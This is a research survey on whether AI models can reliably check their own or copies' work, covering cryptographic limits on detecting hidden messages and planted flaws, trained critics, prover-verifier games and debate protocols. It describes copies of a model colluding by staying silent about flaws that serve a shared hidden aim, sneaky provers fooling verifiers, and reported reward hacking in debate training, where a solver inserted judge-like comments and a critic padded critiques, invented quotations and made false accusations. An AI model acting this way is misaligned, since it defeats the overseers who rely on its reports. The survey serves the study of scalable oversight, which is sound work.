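In December, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at both companies had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The statement is harder to interpret because it doesn't name the algorithms. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred from the US National Security Agency's advice that the weaknesses probably affect 256-bit elliptic curves, which rest on different mathematics from RSA, and that RSA "*might* be fine as an interim solution". The Financial Times, citing two people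 familiar with the matter, reported that the research had not broken RSA-2048, according to bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026). But Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, recounted that Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and said it had received a briefing, advised people to assume that RSA was vulnerable too.

Public evidence suggests that factoring a 617-digit number of this kind is still infeasible. Shor's algorithm would do it quickly, but it needs a larger quantum computer than anyone has built. If factoring became easy, the example could use another calculation that is easy to do and hard to undo. The example would fail completely only if no such calculation existed, in which case most modern cryptography would fail too.

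### Making the author prove its claims

The best reply to the example is that the checker can demand the two primes instead of guessing, and reject the statement if the author won't supply them. Once it has them, it tests that both are prime, multiplies them, compares the result with the published product and reads off the last digit. The author can't supply a different pair, because only one pair of primes has that product. The checker therefore rejects every false statement without having to factor anything.

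In general, this policy puts the burden of proof on the author. Human code reviewers do something similar when they ask for a simpler version of any change that is too hard to follow. The policy is powerful because the checker only has to recognise when the author hasn't ruled out a flaw, instead of having to find one.

A checker that requires proof also rejects true claims that the author can't prove. Suppose an author makes 1,000 claims, of which 950 are true, and can prove 700 of the true ones. The checker accepts those 700 and rejects the other 300. Its miss rate is zero because it rejects all 50 false claims, but it also rejects 250 of the 950 true ones, a false-alarm rate of about 26%.

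Some of those rejections are avoidable. An honest author may have good reason to keep its primes secret, since anyone who learns the primes behind an RSA key can read the messages that the key protects. A cryptographic method called a *zero-knowledge proof* would let the author prove that the smaller prime ends in 3 without revealing anything else about it. But an author may have lost the evidence, or never had any that would satisfy a sceptic. An agent that did nothing improper overnight may be unable to prove it unless something recorded all its actions. A model that says it has no hidden aims is in a worse position, since a model with hidden aims could say the same.

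Outside mathematics, it is often unclear what would count as proof. A shopper who asks which refrigerator suits them best hasn't posed a problem with a defined solution, and probably couldn't say what a right answer would have to satisfy. The same is true of a customer who gives a programmer a vague idea for an app and has to rely on the programmer to explain the options. A checker that accepted only proven claims would have to reject nearly all such advice, which is some of the most useful work models do.

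Supporting evidence can also be deceptive, like the misleading test that came with the broken login code. Demanding evidence works for the primes because checking the evidence is easy and leaves no room for a second deception. A test suite or a written justification is another output by the same author that the checker has to examine. The policy therefore works well where proof is conclusive and easy to check. Developers can extend it by asking for work in a form that is easy to check, but it won't work for everything they would want a model to do.

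### Flaws that no efficient test can find

In the secret primes example, the checker knows it can't confirm the claim. Deceptions that look ordinary are more troubling. Cryptographers have proved that, under standard assumptions, an author can hide some kinds of message in innocent-looking text, and plant some kinds of flaw in software or a trained model, so that no efficient test can distinguish the result from a clean one.

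"Efficient" means the same as "fast" in the definitions of P and NP. "Can't tell" means that the test does better than guessing by at most a negligible amount, so its AUROC is practically 0.5. The proofs show that anyone with a successful test could use it to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. If the problem is intractable, no such test exists. This holds even if the checker is a copy of the author or much more capable than the author, provided that it is limited to efficient methods and doesn't have the author's secret.

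Those assumptions could be false, and AI is now testing them. The unpublished weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found may well disprove one of them. But Anthropic's separate research on lattices, the basis of the main replacements for RSA, left most of cryptographers' beliefs intact. It found no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers. It found a new quantum attack on one family of lattices, but against the current standards that attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks. Several of the proofs about hidden messages and flaws also require only that some suitable hard problem exists, so they would still hold if any particular problem turned out to be easy.

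These theorems limit what a checker can find in the finished output. A checker that watched the author at work might still see it plant the flaw. Developers who suspect that a report contains a hidden message can also have another model rewrite it in different words, which may destroy the message without anyone finding it. The theorems apply only to some messages and some flaws, and only when the author can carry out the method correctly. They are not evidence that any model has done so, and they do not guarantee that most deceptions a model might attempt, such as a misleading summary or a rigged test, would go undetected.

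### Unable or unwilling

In all these cases the checker can't find the deception, but a copy might also find it and keep quiet. Suppose training has given a model some lasting aim that its developers wouldn't approve of, and the author plants a flaw to serve that aim. Its copies have the same weights, so they probably have the same aim, and therefore a reason to leave the flaw out of their reports. They wouldn't need to exchange messages, since each could work out what would serve the shared aim. This problem would remain even if checking were easy and the copy could see everything the author saw. It also calls for different tests. If a copy finds 95% of the flaws that researchers plant, that shows it can find flaws, but not that it would report one that served its own aim, and its silence would look just like a failure to notice. The argument depends on the aim coming from training. If the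 author deceives because of an instruction in its conversation, or because it is desperate to finish one particular task, a copy in a fresh context has no stake in the deception and no obvious reason to cover it up.

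## The case that it can when rewarded for exposing flaws: trained critics and debate

The third position is that rewards can fix two problems with checkers: one that shares the author's aims has a reason not to report flaws, and one with no stake has no particular reason to look hard for them. Suppose training rewards one copy of a model for writing code that passes review, and another copy for each real flaw it finds in that code. The second copy then gains by reporting the login bug. On this view, it doesn't need to be more capable than the author, because it has the same skills and now has a reason to use them.

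Someone still has to decide whether a reported flaw is real, and this judge may understand the code much less well than either copy does. The position therefore also requires the judge's task to stay small, as in Leike's example of a critic that points to one faulty line.

### Training a critic on planted bugs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to find faults in code written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT learned from rewards, whereas Saunders and colleagues' earlier critic had learned by imitating people.

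To train the critic, OpenAI paid programmers to insert a subtle bug into code written by ChatGPT and to describe the bug as if they had caught it in code review. It also gave them a critic model and asked them to check that this model missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. Models then wrote several critiques of the altered code. The programmer who had planted the bug ranked three of these alongside their own description, and rated whether each one found the bug and whether it reported problems that didn't exist. OpenAI trained another model, the *reward model*, to predict the rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

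Filan asked Leike whether a critic might learn to write convincing but empty complaints. Planting the bugs helps with this problem, because the person who planted a bug knows whether a critique has found it. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, which McAleese and colleagues attribute to raters disagreeing more when they had no known bug to look for.

CriticGPT caught far more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On bugs that occurred naturally in ChatGPT's code, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. By a rough estimate, a larger model without this training would have needed about 30 times as much computation in its initial training to improve by the same amount.

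OpenAI also ran the critic on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a person had rated flawless, most of which weren't code. When the critic reported a problem, people who reviewed the answer with its critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases, compared with 6% for second raters who had no critique. The critic was clearly finding problems that people had missed, but most of its critiques didn't lead to a much lower rating.

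CriticGPT made up bugs less often than ChatGPT did but much more often than people did. Critiques that listed more problems were more likely to include the planted bug, but also more likely to include an imaginary one. OpenAI could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and changing the bonus for listing more problems. Programmers who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and invented fewer.

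Because the bugs were planted, this is better evidence about deception than a test on ordinary mistakes would be. Programmers chose many of them to get past an early version of CriticGPT. But the programs were short, and people had planted the flaws, as in Saunders and colleagues' test. McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to plant them instead.

### Training a verifier against a liar

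In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, another OpenAI team (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) set a large model, the *prover*, against a smaller *verifier* on school arithmetic problems. Training rewards the prover for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in its helpful role and with wrong solutions in its sneaky role.

In each round, the verifier first learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones. The researchers know the answers to the problems, so they can tell it which solutions are correct. The prover then practises both roles against this verifier until its wrong solutions are as convincing as its right ones. Some of its solutions go into the training data for the next round's verifier.

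Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. Its early wrong solutions contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones might have a single slip in turning a sentence into an equation. Kirchner and colleagues then trained separate models to fool the verifiers. Until the fourth round, these models could still fool verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's computation. Verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computation withstood every attack after the initial round, at least for the 8,000 training steps that the researchers allowed. As training went on, people given 45 seconds per solution got better at judging the helpful prover's work and worse at judging the sneaky prover's.

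In the most important result for self-checking, however, a verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool from one round to the next. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that a prover very similar to its verifier can more easily simulate the verifier's mistakes, though they couldn't rule out badly chosen training settings. Pessimists make the same argument about copies. This is only one result on easy arithmetic, but it is a problem for the third position because the verifier was trained specifically to catch lies and was as capable as the prover, yet still didn't improve.

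### Critics that check proofs

Later work on trained critics has turned to mathematical proofs, where a correct final answer doesn't show that the reasoning is sound. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) presents a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that writes and checks proofs. To reduce invented flaws, its developers added a step called *meta-verification*, which checks whether the problems the verifier reports are real. They found that this removed many of the invented ones. They also rewarded the model for finding and fixing problems in its own proofs before submitting them. Training alternates between writing and checking, and the developers use extra computation by the verifier to label new, harder proofs without human help.

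This strongly supports the idea that rewards can teach a model to find its own mistakes. General reasoning skill doesn't seem to be enough. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tests models on both writing and checking advanced proofs. The best checker, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rejected only 55.8% of the flawed proofs for the right reason. gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, accepted more than 95% of the valid proofs but correctly rejected only 32% of the flawed ones. On average, the share of flawed proofs that models caught was 12.3 percentage points lower when they had to give the right reason as well as the right verdict. A reward for correct verdicts alone would therefore also have rewarded many rejections made for the wrong reason.

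All of these methods depend at some stage on a person who knows where the flaw is or what the answer should be. Debate is a proposed way to train models on questions where nobody knows either.

### The rules of debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game that a model plays against a copy of itself. Both copies answer the same question and then take turns making short statements, after which a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each copy gains by exposing the other's falsehoods. The debates are mainly for training the model. Afterwards, people can ask it a question and take its opening answer without running a debate.

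The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues didn't prove this, and they said that whether it holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

One of their examples is a debate about where to go on holiday. The first copy, Alice, recommends Alaska. The second, Bob, recommends Bali, which sounds warmer, so he is ahead. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob points out that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, she loses. The judge only has to assess the last point in dispute, without comparing every destination or thinking of the passport problem unaided. Alice can't win by switching to Hawaii either, because Bob has already shown that Alaska wasn't the best answer.

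The same method can expose an error in a long calculation. Suppose Alice says there are 173 prime numbers below 1,024, when there are 172. Bob asks her for separate counts of the lower and upper halves of the range. If she gives the correct figure of 97 for the lower half, she has to claim 76 for the upper half, which contains only 75. Bob picks the upper half, and she has to split that as well. After ten splits they are arguing about whether one number is prime, and the judge tests it. The judge has done ten additions and one test instead of more than a thousand tests, and doubling the range would add only one more split.

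Irving and colleagues compared this with complexity classes. A judge who checks an answer without help can handle problems in NP. With two perfect debaters, the judge can handle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes NP and is probably much larger.

But Bob has to identify which half of the range contains the false count. The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and a real copy may detect that a claim is false without being able to locate the error.

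### Flaws that neither copy can locate

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates about physics problems in which people played both the debaters and the judge. They had found ways to counter several dishonest tactics. For example, when a debater made a vague statement and later reinterpreted it, the opponent could question a saved copy of that debater that hadn't seen the rest of the debate. But they had no remedy for what they called *obfuscated arguments*, long arguments containing a fatal error that neither side can find.

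A dishonest debater can build a flawed argument without knowing where the error is. It picks a claim that would probably be true if its answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It argues that this claim is true and supports the answer, then defends the claim with another chosen the same way, and so on. After enough steps, it has probably assumed several plausible but false claims, which it can use to support nearly any conclusion.

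Suppose the finished argument has 1,000 steps, exactly one of which is false. The honest copy has correctly determined that the conclusion is wrong, perhaps by solving the problem another way, but it can't identify the false step. A judge who checks one step at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the error. To have a 95% chance, the judge would have to check 950 steps, so the debate has saved almost no work.

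The judge can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones can be long too. A dishonest opponent can say that an honest 1,000-step argument must contain a mistake somewhere, and any step the judge checks will look sound whether the argument is honest or obfuscated. Barnes and Christiano could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they studied, and they found no feature that reliably distinguished these arguments from honest ones.

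For example, Alice claims that the 617-digit product of the secret primes is itself prime. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and argues that none of them contains a factor. Both copies can quickly check that the product isn't prime. But Bob can't say which range contains a factor without finding one, which is the hard problem. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this trick would defeat debate in practice, since judges could learn to distrust it, but their physics arguments were harder to dismiss.

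The optimists' point that a copy knows whatever the author knows is also no help against obfuscated arguments, because the author doesn't know which step is false either.

### Betting on the flaw instead of finding it

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob no longer has to locate the false step. Alice, the *prover*, splits her claim into a few subclaims. Bob, the *estimator*, estimates the probability that each one is true. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She then splits that subclaim, and the process repeats until she reaches a statement that a person can judge. Alice gains the size of Bob's error if she is right about its direction and loses that amount if she is wrong. Bob's reward is the negative of hers.

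In the last round of a debate about the argument with one false step in 1,000, Bob is sure that the argument fails but doesn't know where, so he gives each step a 99.9% chance of being true. If Alice picks a step and says that 99.9% is too low, she gains 0.001 in the 999 cases where the step is true and loses 0.999 in the one case where it is false, ignoring the protocol's weighting of the rounds. On average she gains nothing, and she does no better by saying that 99.9% is too high. She could gain only by knowing something about where the false step is, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can match any such knowledge with somewhat more computation than Alice uses.

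These rules are harder on an honest Alice. Suppose all 1,000 steps are true, but Bob insists that the argument fails and again gives each step a 99.9% chance of being true. Alice can say that this is too low and will be right every time, but she gains only 0.001, which is hardly enough to distinguish her from a liar.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that an honest prover can find a *stable* argument, one in which slight doubts about the parts can't add up to serious doubt about the whole. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a chance of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a chance of at most ρε. If a conclusion needs all 1,000 steps, ρ is 1,000, and a 0.1% doubt about each step can be enough to undermine it. They contrast this with the claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. That claim has a ρ of only 4, because a quarter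 of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. To deny it, Bob has to assign large errors to individual studies, and Alice can win much more by pointing them out.

If the argument is stable and the prover can answer every subclaim, an honest prover can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of levels of splitting. Against a good enough estimator, any prover's average payoff is at most that amount multiplied by the share of questions it answers correctly, plus a small error, so a prover that lies more often gets a lower payoff. The estimator's work grows at least eightfold with each extra subclaim in a split, so each split must have few subclaims.

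When an argument isn't stable, the estimator can still beat a lying prover, but an honest prover may lose too. Like demanding proof, the method therefore rejects some true claims because they lack a stable enough argument. We don't know how many important claims have stable arguments, and Barnes and Christiano had doubted that many important decisions do. The first version of the paper also defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Three additional authors fixed the error in the July 2026 version.

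*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports the first attempt to train language models on these rules. The models exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play, which Guan and Hou attribute to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what reinforcement learning can discover. But the models had only about a billion parameters, and in untrained runs the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. The experiment shows that good rules don't guarantee that training will work, but it is weak evidence of what much stronger models would do.

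### What the judge lacks

Experiments with simpler debates have had mixed results, largely because the judges needed different kinds of help. Some lacked information that the debaters had, while others had all the information but lacked the ability to make sense of it.

In Irving and colleagues' own experiment, the judge had limited information. It was a small image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from a few pixels chosen by two debaters. With six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Khan and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about a story that the judge couldn't read. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports in its review of earlier work that stronger debaters helped weaker judges in that experiment, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further.

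In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a model to debate copies of itself and also hid the story from the judge. An AI judge in earlier work had agreed with a lone adviser about 90% of the time, so they trained a better-calibrated judge. Julian Michael explained in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that debate was the only method they tested in which judges became significantly more accurate as the debaters grew stronger.

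These results are only partly relevant to a model that reviews its own code, because the reviewer can usually see the code, whereas a judge that hasn't read a story learns something from any accurate quotation. In a separate 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues gave judges the same information as the debaters, and debate didn't consistently do better than asking the judge directly.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a newer study, suggests when debate does help. A strong model answered programming problems or visual logic puzzles and argued for its answers. In the debates, a copy of that model also acted as a critic, and could agree or disagree with each answer. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The table shows how the judge's score changed when the critic took part. The score gives right and wrong answers equal weight,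 so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The table also shows the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem instead of just summarising what the others had said.

| Author and critic | Judge | Task | Change in score (points) | Judge did its own checking, no critic | Judge did its own checking, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
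| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic lowered the judge's miss rate by 7 to 10 percentage points in three of the five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less of its own checking once it had a critic. The size of the gain also depended on the prompt, and a simpler one cut the first figure in the table to 7.3 points. Letting the two sides reply to each other added no measurable gain, so nearly all of the improvement came from a single critique.

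With only five pairings, the pattern could be a coincidence, but it makes sense because a critic can help a judge only by pointing out what the judge has missed. If the judge is another copy of the same model with the same evidence, a critique may focus its attention but adds no ability. Debate is therefore more promising for helping a weaker judge use two copies of a stronger model than for helping a model judge itself better. The wrong answers here were also mistakes rather than deceptions, and nobody had rewarded the critics for finding them.

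Carro and colleagues tested people as well as models. Their 507 participants judged statements about ten little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of the participants in each experiment started with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one. Each had three turns of up to 100 words. The share of participants who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single copy argued for one of the statements, accuracy didn't improve.

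The experiment falls somewhere between the two kinds, because these judges lacked facts that the debaters knew, but no document was deliberately hidden from them. The debates corrected many false beliefs, but 57.6% is far from reliable when guessing would have given 50%. AI judges, most of which knew more to begin with, gained less. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

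### Training the author and the critic together

Most of these experiments ran debates between models that were already trained, but Irving and colleagues had proposed debate as a training method. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used it that way at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, with difficult mathematics problems. One model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both Alice, who solved the problems, and Bob, who criticised her solutions. A weaker model, acting as judge, saw the problem, the solution and the critique, and voted eight times on each solution. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share.

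Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge by inserting comments into her solutions that looked like the judge's own. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. Her rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to score well without doing the task well. With Bob, the judge stayed accurate for much longer and Alice's accuracy held up. Her accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers.

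Bob also learned to cheat. When Kenton and colleagues put no limit on the length of his critiques, he made them longer and longer and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long ones. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but left him less room to explain a subtle error. With a weaker judge, he made up quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem. Letting her reply made the judge more accurate again. In some runs the researchers told Bob to confirm correct solutions, but he learned to attack them anyway, because agreeing with Alice earned him no reward.

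In a separate test, Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when training rewarded him for the correct verdict. He learned much more slowly when the reward depended on convincing the judge of that verdict. He could check the work but had trouble getting a weaker judge to believe him.

It is less clear that the critic itself needs rewards. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated debate training by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then favouring those that did best with a weaker judge. On programming problems, favouring solutions the judge rated highly lowered accuracy, and adding a critic prevented this. Favouring the most effective critiques didn't measurably improve accuracy further. Kenton and colleagues' early trials suggested that training the critic does matter, because critics that didn't train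 alongside Alice gave results no better than having no critic, and sometimes worse. The results may differ because reinforcement learning can change an author's behaviour much more than choosing among 50 solutions does, leaving a fixed critic unable to keep up. Arcadia also used only 28 questions in its main tests, too few to rule out a small benefit from rewarding the critic.

Kenton and colleagues came closest to testing deception when they told Alice to give wrong final answers. At first she obeyed, sometimes so clumsily that she wrote that she was supposed to be wrong. Training then taught her to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, because correct solutions won more often. She also learned this without Bob, but in that case she went on to fool the judge in other ways. When the researchers told Bob to mislead a weakened judge, training didn't stop him from inventing errors,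 and the judge kept believing him.

They rightly called this a mild test, because Alice's only reason to lie was a line in her prompt, and from the start she lost points for lying. The test doesn't cover the case that worried Christiano, in which a model behaves well in training only so that it can pursue its own aims later.

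## Whether models check answers better than they produce them

Leike's case for self-checking depends on the claim that a model judges answers better than it produces them. Researchers test this by giving models questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems or trivia, and counting how often a checker accepts the right answers and rejects the wrong ones. The wrong answers are mistakes, not attempts to fool the checker, so the results bear on deception only indirectly, but the scoring is objective and the experiments cover dozens of models.

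### Letting a model choose among its own answers

Suppose a model answers a question many times and is right in 40% of its attempts. It then judges each attempt, without seeing the correct answer, and discards the ones it thinks are wrong. If 52% of the remaining answers are right, the model's judgments have raised its accuracy by 12 percentage points. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call this increase the *generation-verification gap*. In slightly simplified notation:

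gap(f, g) = J(f[w(g)]) − J(f)

Here f is the model that answers, g is the model that judges, and J is the average score of a set of answers. The function w turns g's judgments into weights, so f[w(g)] is f's answers with more weight on those g rates highly. In the simplest case, an accepted answer has a weight of one and a rejected answer zero. When a model checks itself, f and g are the same model, and a gap of zero means its judgments didn't help it choose better answers. Saunders and colleagues made a similar comparison between their D and G scores.

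Song and colleagues studied base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training as assistants. They found that the *relative* gap, which is the improvement as a share of what was still possible, grew steadily with the amount of computation used to train the model. The model in the example was wrong 60% of the time and gained 12 points, so its relative gap is 20%. A larger model that goes from 80% to 86% correct gains 6 points, but its relative gap is 30% because it had only 20 points left to gain. The absolute gap didn't grow in the same regular way.

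The growth of the relative gap supports the optimistic view, and it fits OpenAI's earlier finding that larger models wrote helpful critiques of their own summaries more often. But some tasks showed little or no gap. It was close to zero on trivia, presumably because a model that recalls a false answer relies on the same memory when it judges that answer. A finished Sudoku grid is much easier to check than to fill in, but only the largest models showed a gap there, probably because the smaller ones couldn't carry out the check reliably.

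### What a checker adds

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) uses a closely related measure called *verifier gain*, which is the accuracy of the answers a checker accepts minus the answering model's accuracy before checking.

Suppose an author is right 60% of the time and the checker accepts 90% of right answers. Out of 100 answers, the checker accepts 54 of the 60 right ones. If it also accepts half of the 40 wrong ones, it accepts 74 answers, and 73% of those are right. If it accepts only a fifth of the wrong ones, it accepts 62 answers, and 87% of those are right.

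| Author's accuracy | Right answers accepted | Miss rate | Accuracy of accepted answers | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 90% | 60% | 0 points |
| 60% | 90% | 50% | 73% | 13 points |
| 60% | 90% | 20% | 87% | 27 points |
| 95% | 90% | 50% | 97% | 2 points |

A checker that accepts right and wrong answers equally often adds nothing, but a small gain doesn't always mean the checker is poor. If a checker misses half of the wrong answers, it might raise the share of accepted answers that are right by 13 points for an author who is right 60% of the time. The same checker would add only 2 points for an author who is right 95% of the time, because the better author leaves fewer wrong answers to remove. For deception, the miss rate is more important than the gain. A developer who saw only that 97% of the better author's accepted answers were right might not notice that the checker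 accepts half of the wrong ones.

Verifier gain predicts how much answers improve when the author retries until the checker accepts one. Lu and colleagues tested this on 144 author-checker pairs. The prediction matched the actual improvement fairly well after three attempts and better after ten.

### Copies, relatives and strangers

Lu and colleagues measured the gain for 37 models from seven families on nine benchmarks, ranging from Sudoku and school arithmetic to graduate-level science. Each checker received a problem and a proposed answer, reasoned in writing and gave a verdict. The answer came from the checker itself, another model in its family, or a model from a different family.

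The gain from checking was smallest when a model checked its own answers, a little larger when it checked answers from its own family, and largest when it checked answers from other families. Models that were better at solving the problems didn't gain more from checking themselves. They were more likely to pass a wrong answer if it was their own or a relative's, and slightly less likely if it came from another family. Reasoning training greatly improved the Qwen3 models' answers, but it also made them more likely to miss errors in their own answers and lowered their gain from self-checking.

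To test whether resemblance was responsible, the researchers measured how similar the two models' solutions were in content. The checker accepted more wrong answers when the solutions were more similar. For models from different families, the gain also fell clearly as similarity rose. For models from the same family, the gains were too small to show a clear trend.

These comparisons partly confound the similarity between two models with their relative strength. When a strong model checks other families' work, many of the models that produced it are weaker, so there are more mistakes to remove and they may be easier to spot. When it checks its own work, the producer and the checker are equally strong. Some of the advantage of checking other families' work would therefore appear even if similarity made no difference.

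How well a model checks an answer depends heavily on the strength of the model that wrote it. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models check one another's answers. One checker, Qwen2.5-72B, missed 32% of the wrong mathematics answers written by Llama-3.1-8B but 83% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The second figure may be worse because both models are from the Qwen line, but nearly every checker did worse on answers from stronger models. The comparison used only problems that every answering model sometimes got wrong, so the effect isn't just due to strong models failing on harder problems. In their wrong answers, weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong ones tended to make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

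As a result, checking improved the answers of weak and middling models most. On a set of fairly easy problems, Gemma2-9B was about 10 points less accurate than the larger Gemma2-27B. When GPT-4o checked the answers of both, the difference shrank to 2.5 points. When the strongest models wrote the answers, GPT-4o was hardly more useful as a checker than a small open model, since both missed most of the mistakes.

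### Mistakes that survive the first check

Lu and colleagues offer another explanation for why strong models gain so little from checking their own answers: they already checked them while writing. Reasoning models often stop partway through an answer to reconsider. The researchers searched the answers for phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models.

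A simple example shows how this could raise the miss rate. Suppose a model would get 40 out of 100 questions wrong, and could recognise 20 of those answers as wrong if it checked them. If it checks only after finishing, it catches 20 of the 40 errors, so the miss rate is 50%. If it checks while still working and corrects those 20, only the 20 errors it can't recognise remain. A second check by the same model then misses all of them. The miss rate rises to 100%, even though the model checks equally well in both cases and gives better answers in the second.

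The phrase counts are only indirect evidence, because a model can write "wait" without checking anything, and the four families differ in many other ways. Lu and colleagues also suspect that models are biased towards reasoning that resembles their own. This would be similar to *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs above equally good ones by others. Both explanations may be true.

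These results seem to contradict those of Song and colleagues, who found that self-checking became more useful as models grew. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to the older models in the earlier study, which rarely checked themselves unprompted. The two studies also use different measures. Verifier gain is absolute, so it can shrink for a stronger model while the relative gap grows, as it did in the example of 12 points and 6 points. The rise in the miss rate is harder to reconcile with Song and colleagues' finding, unless it occurs because models have already corrected the mistakes they can detect.

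### Where checking has a shortcut

In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, checking helped most on Sudoku, 3-SAT and mathematics problems, and least on questions that depend on factual knowledge. Leike's argument predicts this pattern. A checker can test a proposed 3-SAT solution clause by clause, but it needs the same knowledge as the author to check a claim about who won a battle.

Checking helped less on some tasks, including multiplying two matrices (grids of numbers). There is a shortcut for checking the product, though Lu and colleagues say there isn't. The checker can multiply both sides of the claimed equation by a random column of numbers and see whether the results match. For large matrices, this takes far less work than repeating the multiplication, and a few tries almost always expose a wrong product. A general-purpose model doesn't benefit from the shortcut if it doesn't think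 of it or can't do the arithmetic reliably.

Models seem to neglect shortcuts quite often when checking answers. Zhou and colleagues found that checkers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so a checker that solves it wrongly may reject a right answer. On the harder problems, the checker's own solution contained a mistake in 39% of the cases where it rejected a right answer. Difficulty therefore mainly led checkers to reject a larger share of right answers, and had no consistent effect on how often they accepted wrong ones. On hard mathematics problems, even the best checkers levelled off at about 65% on a score that gives right and wrong answers equal weight, where guessing would score 50%.

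If a model checks an answer by solving the problem again, checking is no easier for it than answering, which weakens the analogy between AI checking and NP. The second attempt can still help, because a model that is usually right will often get a different result when its first was wrong. It helps least when the model repeats the same mistake.

### Recognising a fact and recalling it

People can often recognise a name that they couldn't recall. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) tested whether language models show the same difference. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease. During training they repeatedly asked the models to name the cure, and separately asked whether a particular cure was the right one. All the models learned to recognise the facts before they could produce them. When training moved on to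 unrelated facts, the ability to recognise the old ones also lasted longer than the ability to produce them.

Larger models showed a similar pattern with real facts. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the final scores of basketball games from around 2013. It produced the right score only half the time, but it accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Suppose two people disagree about a score and one is right. If the model judges the two scores separately and its errors are independent, it will accept only the right score about 70% of the time and only the wrong score about 2% of the time. In the remaining cases it will accept both or neither.

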